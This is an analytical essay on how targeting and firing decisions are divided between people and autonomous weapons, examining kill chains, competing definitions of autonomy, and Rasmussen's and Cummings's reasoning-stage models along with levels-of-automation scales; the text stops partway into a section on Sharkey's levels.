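# Dividing Reasoning and Decisions Between Humans and Autonomous Weapons Under Complexity and Uncertainty

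## What an autonomous weapon decides, and what makes the decision hard

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which detects and destroys enemy radar emitters, dates from the early 1990s and arguably qualifies, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026). *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) surveyed 381 military systems and found that most weapons able to acquire and engage targets on their own were defensive. Crews supervise these weapons and let them fire automatically only when an attack leaves too little time for a person to respond. The only offensive type was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until a target appears.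 People set the area, loitering time and target category beforehand.

Whoever designs or commands an autonomous weapon has to decide which tasks a person does, which the machine does and which they share. Engineers call this function allocation, and the right answer depends heavily on the mission. One mission might send a missile to a building that analysts have already mapped, while another might send a drone to find one particular person. The engineer and former US Navy pilot Mary Cummings drew a similar contrast in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), which sets out a four-stage model of reasoning that runs from trained reflex to expert judgment. She thought the first mission was well within reach, since many countries already own missiles that do it. She thought the second was not, because a drone could not establish from live imagery that it had found the right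 person and that its weapon would kill nobody else.

That answer is now nine years old. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. So a machine can probably complete such an attack, but this doesn't show how often it strikes the right object, which is what Cummings doubted.

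The two missions differ largely in whether people can finish the difficult work before launch. For the missile, people have already found the building, identified it and decided to destroy it, so the missile mostly has to navigate. People cannot finish this work before the drone launches, because the facts that matter (where the person will be and who will be standing nearby) do not exist yet.

### The steps of an attack

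Militaries divide an attack into steps and call the sequence a kill chain. A common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Finding means detecting something that might be a target, and fixing means establishing what and where it is. Tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting is the actual decision about whether to attack, with what, and when. Engaging means carrying out the strike, and assessing means checking what it did.

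*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that a designer can automate any of these steps without automating the others, and can even automate only part of a step. The finding step, for example, may involve software that gathers data, software that interprets it and software that flags an object as hostile, and a person could do any one of these jobs instead.

Existing weapons divide decisions between operators and software in different ways. Operators flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, until the final dive, when the munition took over and could pursue the chosen target even if its data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone strike on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets, while onboard software could identify and rank targets and correct the flight path if the signal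 was lost. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can complete an entire mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. Just Security, which describes all three cases, concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on its capabilities and partly on whether a military chooses to let it use them.

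The order in which people and software act also matters. Lundgren and Wood regard software that tracks a target a person has already identified as much less troubling than software that finds a target and passes it to a person to track. In the second case, the person is tracking a target that only software has identified.

### From sensing to acting

People handle tasks like these by perceiving something, thinking about what to do, and acting, in a repeated cycle known as the perception–cognition–action loop. Cummings describes how engineers build a version of this loop into machines. Sensors collect data, software interprets it, a control program chooses an action, and motors, fins or a warhead carry out the action. The loop then repeats with fresh sensor data.

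The middle of the loop can be very crude. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's example, a landmine follows a single rule and detonates if the weight on it lies between two set values. More elaborate systems hold a world model, a continually updated picture of their surroundings, which lets them keep track of things their sensors cannot currently detect. The most flexible systems also have a numerical goal and compare possible actions by how far each would advance it. The European air-to-air missile Meteor steers this way, combining sensor readings with its world model to compute the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that people chose beforehand.

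Every step after building the world model depends on how accurate the model is and how quickly it updates. Cummings illustrates this by comparing drones with driverless cars. For a drone in transit, the model is little more than a map of preferred routes, obstacle heights and no-fly zones. Radar shows which altitudes are clear, and GPS coordinates give the destination. A driverless car also needs a map, but it must track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian too, and estimate where each will be in a few seconds. It has to recompute the possible points of collision constantly and can't compute everything in time, so it acts on a best estimate with some level of confidence.

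A missile flying to a mapped building can use a world model like the drone's. A drone looking for a person has no harder a time navigating, but deciding whether to release a weapon requires a model closer to the car's. That model must predict where all the moving figures will be when the weapon arrives, and it must also identify which one is the target and who the others are. A machine can therefore be excellent at flying a mission and poor at judging whether to release its weapon.

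### Competing definitions of "autonomous"

Cummings distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by how they reason. An automated system follows fixed if–then rules, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system reasons probabilistically, computing a best guess from its sensor data, so it may behave differently when given the same input again.

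The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out reasoning. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

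Cummings and the Pentagon classify Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, differently. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings calls Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome primarily automated. Cummings explains that such defences have the authority to launch because even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react. A Patriot battery that uses this authority selects and engages incoming missiles with no further input, so under the Pentagon's definition it is an autonomous weapon system, of the type that an operator supervises and can override. Cummings describes the Tomahawk cruise missile as a hybrid of automated and autonomous technology because it navigates by a form of computer vision. But people choose its target, often after days or weeks of planning, so under the Pentagon's definition it is semi-autonomous,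 and therefore less autonomous than Patriot.

Cummings's definition concerns how predictable a weapon is, and the Pentagon's concerns who makes the final choice. Neither is wrong, but both draw awkward boundaries. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, algorithms that can give different results for the same input are rare in weapons and other safety-critical systems, so few weapons would count as autonomous under a strict reading of Cummings's test. Most weapons that meet her definition probably do so through its broader half, guessing from imperfect data. Lundgren and Wood observe that definitions like the Pentagon's are broad enough to include landmines, and the directive has to exclude mines by name.

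Diplomats have also struggled to agree on a definition. Britain's defence ministry once used "autonomous" only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still found no agreed definition in international use. A United Nations expert group has since settled on one for *lethal* autonomous weapons. It is close to the American definition but limited to systems capable of engaging a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted rocket can also kill people.

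### Complexity and uncertainty

Complexity is the number of interacting objects, variables and possible actions that a decision must take into account. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) defines uncertainty as the inability to determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded.

Draughts is complex because the game could continue in an enormous number of ways, but there is no uncertainty about the position, since both players see every piece. Deciding whether to fire on a single truck on an empty road is a simple problem with only two options, fire or hold, but the right choice depends on who is inside, which may be uncertain. Cummings judged that identifying a specific truck carrying specific people, with enough certainty to launch a weapon, was several orders of magnitude harder for a computer than telling a car from a bicycle at close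 range.

Faster computers help with draughts but not with the truck, where only another sensor, another source or more waiting can supply the missing fact. The driverless car shows how complexity and uncertainty add to each other. When there is more to compute than time allows, the machine has to approximate, and a situation that was knowable in principle becomes uncertain in practice. Boulanin and Verbruggen treat both as features of a complex environment, which includes clutter and moving objects as well as partial visibility and opponents who try to defeat the system. That grouping is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how hard a machine will be to build, but it doesn't separate the difficulties that more computing power can relieve from those it can't.

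Uncertainty can come from the environment, the operator or the machine. Cummings's environmental example is birds near an airport, which an engine may on rare occasions ingest; for a weapon, the equivalents would be smoke, decoys or a civilian who walks into view. Operators add uncertainty because human performance varies, and people struggle to focus for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Machines add it when sensors degrade or when algorithms involve chance. All three sources contributed to the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice formed on the airspeed sensors, the pilots received false readings, and they lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope.

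Uncertainty inside the machine is especially hard to deal with because the machine's output may not show it. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe experiments in which image-recognition software correctly labelled a picture of a lion, then labelled it a library after a change too small for the human eye to notice. In other experiments, software assigned familiar labels, with over 99 per cent confidence, to images that people could not recognise as anything. These experiments date from the middle of the last decade and are a poor guide to the error rates of current software, but they show that the confidence a system reports can itself be wrong.

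### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually sort weapons by whether a person is in, on, or out of the loop. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person acts, typically by approving the target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor intervenes. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene. The first category corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons, so a weapon with a working override still counts as autonomous.

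The same weapon can move between these positions, and so can a whole military. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive has described the operator as being in the loop in actual use. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a human initiating actions in current practice, and future systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

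The labels also don't specify *when* the person decides. The U.S. Department of Defense classes many fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target or a "specific target group" before launch, even though nobody controls the missiles afterward. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that the commander's original choice still covers what they hit, because the delay has made the targets uncertain again.

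A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places it within another military description of decision-making, the observe–orient–decide–act loop. The software covers the first two stages by interpreting raw intelligence and assembling a picture of the situation, and it can then generate and rank courses of action for the third. An autonomous weapon system goes on to choose a target and act. One commercial decision-support system is MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, which combines satellite, radar and other data, detects and tracks objects such as vehicles, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met.

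The boundary between a person deciding and a weapon deciding is clear on paper, but less clear when the person sees only what the software has selected and has seconds to respond. Partly for this reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls for governments to treat the entire kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

Whatever the arrangement, the people responsible for an attack have three basic duties under international humanitarian law. They must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (distinction), must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality), and must take all feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians (precaution). Boulanin and Verbruggen consider it debatable whether anyone could, or should, put proportionality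 and precaution into terms a computer can reason with, because both require qualitative judgment and programmers have no objective measure of whether the machine judged correctly.

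## Four stages of reasoning: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings uses the four-stage model to argue that people should keep more of the work as uncertainty rises. The model puts very different kinds of thinking on one scale, such as keeping a missile on course and weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Its lower three stages come from research on how people run nuclear power stations.

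### Rasmussen's three levels

Jens Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic-energy laboratory. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had earlier designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen observed that highly automated plants can run their planned functions without staff, but depend on staff to handle whatever the designers failed to foresee. Control-panel designers therefore had to predict how operators would behave in rare emergencies as well as on ordinary days. He sorted that behaviour into three levels.

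At the skill level, a person forms an intention and the body carries it out without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. People usually can't explain how they do it. At the rule level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, which may come from experience, a colleague or a manual. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so the person has to spell out the goal, work out how the system functions, and test possible plans, usually mentally rather than on the real system.

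The same instrument can serve the skill, rule and knowledge stages. Rasmussen's example is a flow meter on a pipe with a valve. An operator who wants to keep the flow at a set value watches the needle and corrects every deviation, and Rasmussen calls the reading a *signal*. If the valve is shut but the needle still shows a flow, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter, so the reading is a *sign* that triggers a stored action. If the needle still shows a flow after that, no rule applies, and the operator has to think about how the pipe works and what might have gone wrong, perhaps a leak. The reading is then a *symbol*, something to reason with.

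Moving from rules to knowledge is difficult, and Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge using the emergency procedures, which engineers had based on the accidents they anticipated. Another said the crew kept trying to determine which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

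Rasmussen wanted to help engineers design displays, and his levels describe people. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen later turned the levels into the principle that an interface should not force people to think at a higher level than their task requires. Neither work offers a method for dividing jobs between people and computers.

### What Cummings added

Cummings turned the classification into such a method in 2014. Engineers already had Fitts's list, a 1951 inventory of what people and machines each do better, and levels of automation, a scale from a human doing everything to a computer acting without informing anyone. She thought these tools accounted too little for uncertainty and the kind of thinking a task requires. So she drew Rasmussen's levels as a rising sequence, with uncertainty on the vertical axis, and marked computers as relatively stronger at the bottom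 and humans at the top.

She also added expertise as a fourth stage. She argued that people can become knowledgeable about a task through repetition, but become experts only by using that knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure is less of an expert than one who has handled many failures in the same number of hours.

Her 2014 advice on automating each stage was as follows.

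| Stage | Example from flying | Advice on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate, if sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Following the procedure for an engine warning light | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Deciding where to land after losing both engines | Software can help organise, filter and synthesise data |
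| Expertise | Coping with many different failures | Human reasoning is superior, with software as a teammate |

She divided tasks between humans and computers a little more sharply when she applied the model to weapons. In 2014 she described rule-based and knowledge-based work as best suited to people and computers working together. According to the summary of her 2017 paper, computers can be superior in some skill-based and rule-based tasks, and humans are superior in tasks that need judgment and knowledge under significant uncertainty. A reader of that summary could easily conclude that each task should go to either a human or a computer alone, which was not her original view.

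### Skills: holding an aircraft steady

Student pilots spend most of their training learning to read the instruments, compare the aircraft's actual state with the intended one, and correct the difference. An autopilot does the same with equations. If the aircraft should be at 10,000 feet and the altimeter reads 9,900, the error is 100 feet. The autopilot raises the nose by an amount that depends on the error, measures again, and repeats.

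This constant feedback makes the task easy to automate. Computers also don't tire, and they don't have the half-second delay between seeing and acting that people do. Aircraft have been landing themselves for years, more smoothly than pilots do. Driverless mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep them from wearing ruts that human drivers struggle to cross.

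All of this assumes that the sensors work. If a sensor is faulty, a machine can perfectly correct an error that doesn't exist. When Cummings wrote in 2014, surgeons still guided robotic instruments by hand because the robots lacked sensors reliable enough to close the feedback loop. Driverless cars could park themselves but had great trouble following a traffic officer's gestures.

Rasmussen wrote that people only occasionally work by correcting an error signal, in slow, precise jobs such as drawing or assembly. In fast movements the senses can't keep up, so people act on a prediction and use what they sense to keep an internal model up to date. Cummings, however, treats error correction as Rasmussen's account of skill in general, and remarks that control engineers learn exactly the same thing. Rasmussen's distinction is no objection to autopilots, but it means a task can be pure skill for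 a person and still be hard to reduce to an error and a correction. For example, experienced drivers find a busy junction effortless partly because they predict, without noticing, what other people will do.

### Rules: the fire light and the lost link

When a fire light comes on, pilots first stabilise the aircraft, which is a skill. Then they look up the correct procedure, because there are too many to memorise. Feedback is worse at this stage because a pilot working through a long procedure may not find out until the end that it was the wrong one, whereas a pilot who drifts off altitude can see the error at once.

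Computers are well suited to following if–then rules. Much of a nuclear reactor runs automatically because engineers derived the rules from basic physics and the sensors measure the plant's state accurately. When Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, loses contact with its operators, it follows a stored rule and lands itself at an emergency airfield. Cummings notes that nobody had shown the drone could reason through every situation it might meet.

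Johnson, in *Rasmussen*, lists three typical errors at this level: misjudging the situation, applying the wrong rule, and misremembering the right one. A computer largely avoids the last of these, but it can still make the other two because it has to recognise the situation before it can pick a procedure, and recognition again depends on sensors. Pilots have the same trouble when one alarm sound can stand for several faults. Route-planning software can fail in another way. It finds the fastest path based on the information it has, but that path may be useless if the information omits an accident or a change in the weather.

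A task can move to a different stage if people do some of the work in advance. For a strike on a fixed target, people make some of the judgments during the long planning before the flight. The pilot's task is then largely rule-based, and mostly consists of checking a prescribed set of conditions before releasing the weapon. Cummings argued in Technology and Society that smart missiles could take over this task, and often had, because so little uncertainty remained by the time of the flight.

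### Knowledge and expertise: the Hudson River landing

Cummings's main example of knowledge-based reasoning is US Airways Flight 1549. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the official US accident report, describes how the Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust in January 2009 and came down in the Hudson River, about 8.5 miles from LaGuardia Airport. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to choose between the river and a nearby runway. As Cummings tells it, he used a mental model of the aircraft and its surroundings to simulate his options quickly, and chose the river. All 155 people on board survived. No autopilot at the time could have responded this way, and Cummings wrote that this was still true in 2017.

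The crew did turn to a rule, the checklist for a dual engine failure. According to the investigators' findings, republished by the FAA (2025), this checklist did not fully apply, and the crew would have been more likely to complete one written for a failure at low altitude. So the captain faced a knowledge-based problem partly because nobody had written the right procedure.

Sullenberger chose where to land, but the aircraft's automation also did much of the work of getting it there safely. Cummings explains that when an A320 loses both engines, its flight computers trim the aircraft, compute the ideal glide speed and adjust the pitch for landing, which pilots find hard to maintain themselves. The computers needed electricity, so it mattered that Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup generator, even though the crew could not finish the checklist. According to the FAA,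 this kept the aircraft's protections working, including one that prevents a stall.

A perfectly informed computer might not have made the same choice. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* reported that the aircraft could just have made it back to LaGuardia if the captain had turned around immediately. That would have left him almost no time to assess the situation, and the investigators considered the river the better choice under the circumstances. Better sensors might have helped a person and a computer equally. The NTSB (2010) noted in a safety letter that engine sensors could detect a problem but not identify the kind of damage.

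Luck also helped. AVweb's *NTSB Releases "Miracle" Report* lists good visibility, calm winds and nearby rescuers among the reasons everyone survived. One success under these conditions can't show how often experienced pilots make good decisions in emergencies. Rasmussen thought that success could not validate a model of human performance, and that only tests of its limits and errors could.

Cummings's fourth stage, expertise, involves judgment, intuition and the quick assessment of a situation. Experts often decide in what she calls a "fast and frugal" manner, a phrase from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues. They choose a course of action without comparing every alternative, because they may not have time. She gives weapons release as an example.

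Knowledge and expertise are hard to tell apart. Cummings classifies the Hudson landing as knowledge, but a captain who chooses quickly, under great time pressure, without working through every option, fits her description of an expert at least as well. The difference seems to lie more in the person's experience than in the reasoning. That makes expertise more useful for deciding whom to put in charge than for sorting tasks.

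Feedback on expert decisions can be slow or never arrive. Pilots who survive an engine failure learn a lot from it, but an officer who approves a strike on a vehicle may never find out who was inside. If expertise comes from handling many uncertain cases, as Cummings says, then learning how those cases turned out should matter a great deal.

### Why the human share should grow with uncertainty

Cummings gives several reasons why people should take on more as uncertainty rises, and they aren't equally strong.

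Machines depend on their sensors for an accurate world model, but a drone's operator looks through the same camera. Smoke that hides a truck from the drone also hides it from the operator. Dependence on sensors is therefore a reason to prefer the operator only if they have another source of information, such as a radio call from nearby troops, or can make more sense of a bad picture.

Rule sets are always incomplete, because designers can't list every situation in advance. Cummings adds that under high uncertainty it is hard even to tell which rules apply. Better computers would not make the rules complete, because the limit is what designers can foresee. Written orders for soldiers are incomplete for the same reason, but a soldier can at least ask what the orders were for.

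Algorithms are also brittle: they work under the conditions their designers anticipated and can fail badly outside them. Cummings mainly has in mind optimisation software, which considers only the measurable variables its designers chose to include. Weather and enemy movements can make its best answer wrong. In one experiment she cites, a single operator controlled several robots in a search task. Letting the operator coach the automated planner improved results by up to 50 per cent over the automation alone. This is decent evidence that people and software should work together in uncertain conditions, but not that a person should take over completely.

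Her fourth reason is induction, the ability to form general rules from specific pieces of information. Someone who has seen two or three vans serving as makeshift ambulances may recognise the next one, even if it looks different. Cummings considers induction essential when a decision needs both visual and moral judgment. But people also generalise badly from a few cases, and an operator who has recently seen two vans carrying bombs may draw the opposite conclusion from the same picture.

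Experts can make fast and frugal decisions, which leave out information by design. But in her later article for Technology and Society, Cummings wrote that time pressure makes people in combat prone to biases that stop them from evaluating all the relevant information. Leaving information out is bias rather than expertise if the information mattered, and the person deciding often can't tell whether it did.

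### One mission, stage by stage

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to watch a stretch of road. Its rules of engagement allow attacks on armoured vehicles in a marked area, forbid any attack within 300 metres of a clinic, and require the drone to hold fire if civilians are nearby.

The autopilot would fly the drone there, since flying is a skill for which it has good sensors and constant feedback. Software would also plan the route around no-fly zones, though an operator might change it after hearing about a new air-defence battery. If the link failed on the way, nobody could intervene, and the drone would follow a stored rule, as Global Hawk does. A person would have chosen that rule before take-off.

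The rules of engagement are harder to assign because each mixes a simple test with a judgment about facts. Measuring the distance to the clinic is arithmetic, so the machine can do it. Establishing that a shape on the road is an armoured vehicle, or that no civilians are near it, requires perception. By Cummings's reasoning, a person should make these judgments unless the machine has proved reliable in similar conditions.

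Then a farm lorry appears, heading for the front line. Several people are sitting in the back, and it is towing something under a tarpaulin that could be a field gun or a seed drill. Whoever wrote the rules did not think of this case. The lorry isn't armoured, so a literal reading forbids an attack, but the commander might well want to stop a gun from reaching the front.

An officer would now have to reason from knowledge, by thinking of possible explanations and looking for evidence to tell them apart. The officer could ask nearby troops, wait to see where the lorry stops, or check whether it came from a farm. Software could follow the lorry and search earlier footage, the supporting role Cummings gives it at this stage. An officer with long experience in the area might also know how gun crews there usually travel. The decision to fire or hold would stay with the officer, because it depends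 on what the rules were meant to achieve as well as on what the lorry is towing.

Experience helps the officer know what to ask and when to wait, but it can't reveal what is under a tarpaulin. If no further information arrives, the officer is guessing too.

A more basic problem is that the drone has to detect when its rules no longer apply. If its software mislabels the lorry as an armoured vehicle, a rule will seem to fit, and the officer may never learn that there was a decision to make. The Three Mile Island operator made a similar mistake by using a procedure meant for other accidents to interpret a gauge. Dividing work by stage requires a reliable way to detect that the stage has changed, and the four-stage model doesn't include one.

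The officer may also be out of reach. If jamming cuts the link just as the lorry appears, the model assigns the decision to someone who can't make it. The drone then needs a default, such as holding fire, which somebody has to choose before launch without knowing about the lorry. Holding fire protects the people in the back but may let a gun through.

### Problems with the scale

Cummings states that the stages form a continuum without clear thresholds. Her uncertainty axis also has no units, so a designer can't use it to work out how much uncertainty should trigger a handover. This is understandable because the diagram came from teaching. Over more than a decade of teaching engineers, she had found it the most effective way to make them see the problem. Four years later, *Informing Autonomous System Design Through the Lens of Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Behaviors* (Cummings, 2018)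 still presented it as a way to help people from different technical backgrounds think about function allocation. Lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU summarise her 2018 position more ambitiously, as advocating the model as a basis for designing high-risk autonomous systems. The model can help designers ask good questions, but they would need measurements from elsewhere to answer them.

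The stages also describe how familiar a task is to a particular agent, which differs from how hard the task is to automate. Rasmussen noted that the boundary between skills and rules depends on a person's training and attention. An engine fire might be a knowledge-based problem for a novice and a rule-based one for an airline captain. Machines have different strengths from people. A driver understands a traffic officer's wave with almost no thought, but this was very hard for the driverless cars of 2014. Computers had long been good at chess, which demands careful reasoning from people.

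Cummings can explain the chess case by the low uncertainty of a chess position, but that explanation depends mostly on uncertainty and little on the stage of reasoning. Uncertainty often increases with the stage, but it doesn't have to. A pilot landing in sudden gusts is using a skill under considerable uncertainty, while a mathematician working on an unfamiliar problem may face almost none. For a weapon, asking what is uncertain and who could find out would probably be more informative than asking which stage the task belongs to.

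Most tasks use several stages at once. Rasmussen warned in the caption to his diagram that the levels interact and are not alternatives. Even supervising a machine involves all of them. *SRK as a framework for the development of training for effective interaction* points out that operators of automation with several modes need procedures and skills, and also have to reason about whether to use the automation at all. Giving the lower stages to a machine therefore creates new work for the person at the upper ones.

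It may also leave that person less prepared. According to the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings told a workshop that mastering basic skills frees people's attention for rules, then for knowledge and finally for expertise. She expected automation to keep pushing people up this scale. But if people develop expertise by first practising basic skills, automating the tasks that use those skills removes some of that practice. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about companies that use AI, and suggest that systems should sometimes return even fully automatable tasks to people so that they keep their skills. Their position paper doesn't test the idea. For a military, regular simulator training might serve the same purpose.

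Marx and colleagues still use Rasmussen's levels to divide decisions between people and AI, but they also consider other factors, including how severe the consequences are and how clear the goal is. Both seem important for weapons. Misreading a truck is much more serious if the drone is about to fire than if it is only taking photographs, even though the uncertainty is the same. Cummings recognises this when she contrasts a thermostat's error with a weapon's, but her diagram doesn't include the severity of the consequences.

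The model's most serious limitation is that it compares people with machines without showing how well either performs. Suppose that, in a very uncertain situation, an officer identifies targets correctly 60 per cent of the time and a machine 50 per cent. The officer is better but would still be wrong four times in ten. Ranking the two can't justify an attack that neither can carry out reliably, and the right choice might be to wait or not to attack at all.

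In Technology and Society, Cummings wrote that people were better than the algorithms of 2019 at identifying targets consistently, but were very error-prone in real situations. She therefore wanted autonomous weapons to be proven better than people before anyone used them against moving targets, and argued that militaries would be obliged to use weapons that met this standard.

The evidence she presented at the 2018 workshop was also mixed. In a small experiment on flying an army drone, people did better under normal conditions when they supervised a computer than when they controlled the drone manually. During a simulated accident, supervision could slow things down, though the results were no worse than with manual control. So people had the most trouble with supervision in roughly the situations where the model relies on them most.

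### Which claims depend on the technology of 2017

Cummings supported her view of machines with figures that are now outdated. One image-recognition algorithm identified objects with 15.8 per cent accuracy when choosing among some 22,000 categories, while others reached 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000 categories. In 2014 she attributed the 15.8 per cent result to an algorithm that learned from unlabelled images, but in 2017 she said the algorithm needed 10 million labelled ones. The inconsistency matters because she used the need for labels as evidence that machines learn less efficiently than people. Either way, the result reflects how poor image recognition was in the early 2010s and is no guide to what a weapon can recognise today.

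The same goes for her example of IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer that she thought people had mistaken for a machine with real knowledge, and for her statement that no autonomous system in operation could reason at the upper two stages. The version of her paper that Chatham House republished in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018) included a newer failure, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after failing to detect her in reportedly near-ideal conditions. The crash was a fair warning about the cars of 2018 and about trusting a system because conditions look easy, but it is little evidence of how often current systems make such mistakes.

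Her broadest technical claim, that data-driven algorithms "cannot generalize", was too strong as a permanent rule. How well a system copes with situations unlike its training data is a matter of degree, which engineers have to measure for each system and setting. Marx and colleagues still describe AI as potentially unpredictable in novel situations in 2026, so the concern remains even though her examples are dated, but it no longer follows that a person will do better.

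Other parts of her argument don't depend on the state of AI. Designers will never foresee every case, and neither people nor computers can extract a fact from information that doesn't contain it. Cummings wrote that both guess from incomplete information when they reason at the knowledge level. Better software may make better guesses from the same picture of the lorry. If it does, the case for giving that decision to the officer has to rest on what else the officer knows, or on who should be held responsible for the result.

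## Scales and rules for sharing control of a weapon

The four-stage model divides an attack by the kind of reasoning each task needs. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have also divided it by ability, authority, moral and legal duty, and when a person decides. They sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

### Ability: Fitts's list

In 1950, ten American psychologists began drawing up a research plan for air traffic control. Their 1951 report for the National Research Council, edited by Paul Fitts, compared people with the machines of the day. They thought people were better at detection, perception, improvisation, induction and long-term memory. They thought machines were faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, short-term storage of information, deduction and doing several things at once.

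For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, such a list fairly clearly favors giving tracking and aiming to the machine, because both need speed and repetition. For a drone looking for a vehicle in a town, a designer following the list would leave detection and perception to a person. That was sound advice in 1951, but radar and image-recognition software now do a large part of both jobs. Fitts's team limited its claims to "present-day machines", so anyone who uses the list has to redo the comparison as machines change.

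Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to dividing tasks by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). They argued that such lists wrongly assume a designer can move a task between people and machines and leave everything else unchanged. In practice, automation changes the work that remains, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. For example, if software takes over a sailor's search of a radar screen for incoming missiles, the sailor has to judge alarms without the feel for the surrounding traffic that comes from hours of searching, which may well be harder than the original job.

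Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can get along. That is a good question, but answering it doesn't settle who may fire the weapon. Someone still has to assign that authority and then review the whole job that the assignment has created.

Fitts's team had already urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They also suggested the reverse, with machines monitoring people and preventing dangerous mistakes. For example, modern software might check every proposed strike against a list of hospitals and block any that match. Many later proposals for weapons nevertheless rely on a person to catch the machine's errors.

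### Authority: ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report is the source of the best-known scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much authority the computer has. In the version that Cummings reproduces, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and only one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It then informs the person in every case at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

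The top of the scale suits robots better than weapons. An operator who learns afterwards that a robot arm has picked up the wrong object can put it back. A report after a strike does not help whoever was at the target, though it may prevent a second mistake. The scale also does not account for how long the person has to veto an action, so two seconds and twenty minutes both count as level 6.

A single number can hide other differences too. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, apply the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Two drone operators might each approve every strike, which puts both drones at level 5 for deciding. One operator watches live video and picks out the vehicles unaided. The other sees a map on which software has already coloured some vehicles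 red for hostile. The second operator's approval is a weaker check, because the software has done the analysis and the map doesn't show what it missed. If the software has coloured an ambulance red, the operator may never see the markings on its roof.

This refinement makes the scale much more useful for weapons, where the argument is usually about the decision to fire and the errors often enter earlier. It still describes an arrangement without recommending one. Cummings reports that critics, including the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, thought such scales concentrated on giving each function to one side and neglected collaboration. Her example of collaboration is a 2005 chess competition in which two novices with three computers beat both the Hydra chess computer and grandmasters who had one computer each. It is hard to say what level of automation the novices were using, since they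 and their computers were working on the same decision. (The example has aged, because chess engines have become so strong that human help adds little. An advantage for the team over the machine alone may not last.)

### Time to think: Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he adapted research on levels of automation to ask whether the operator has a real chance to think.

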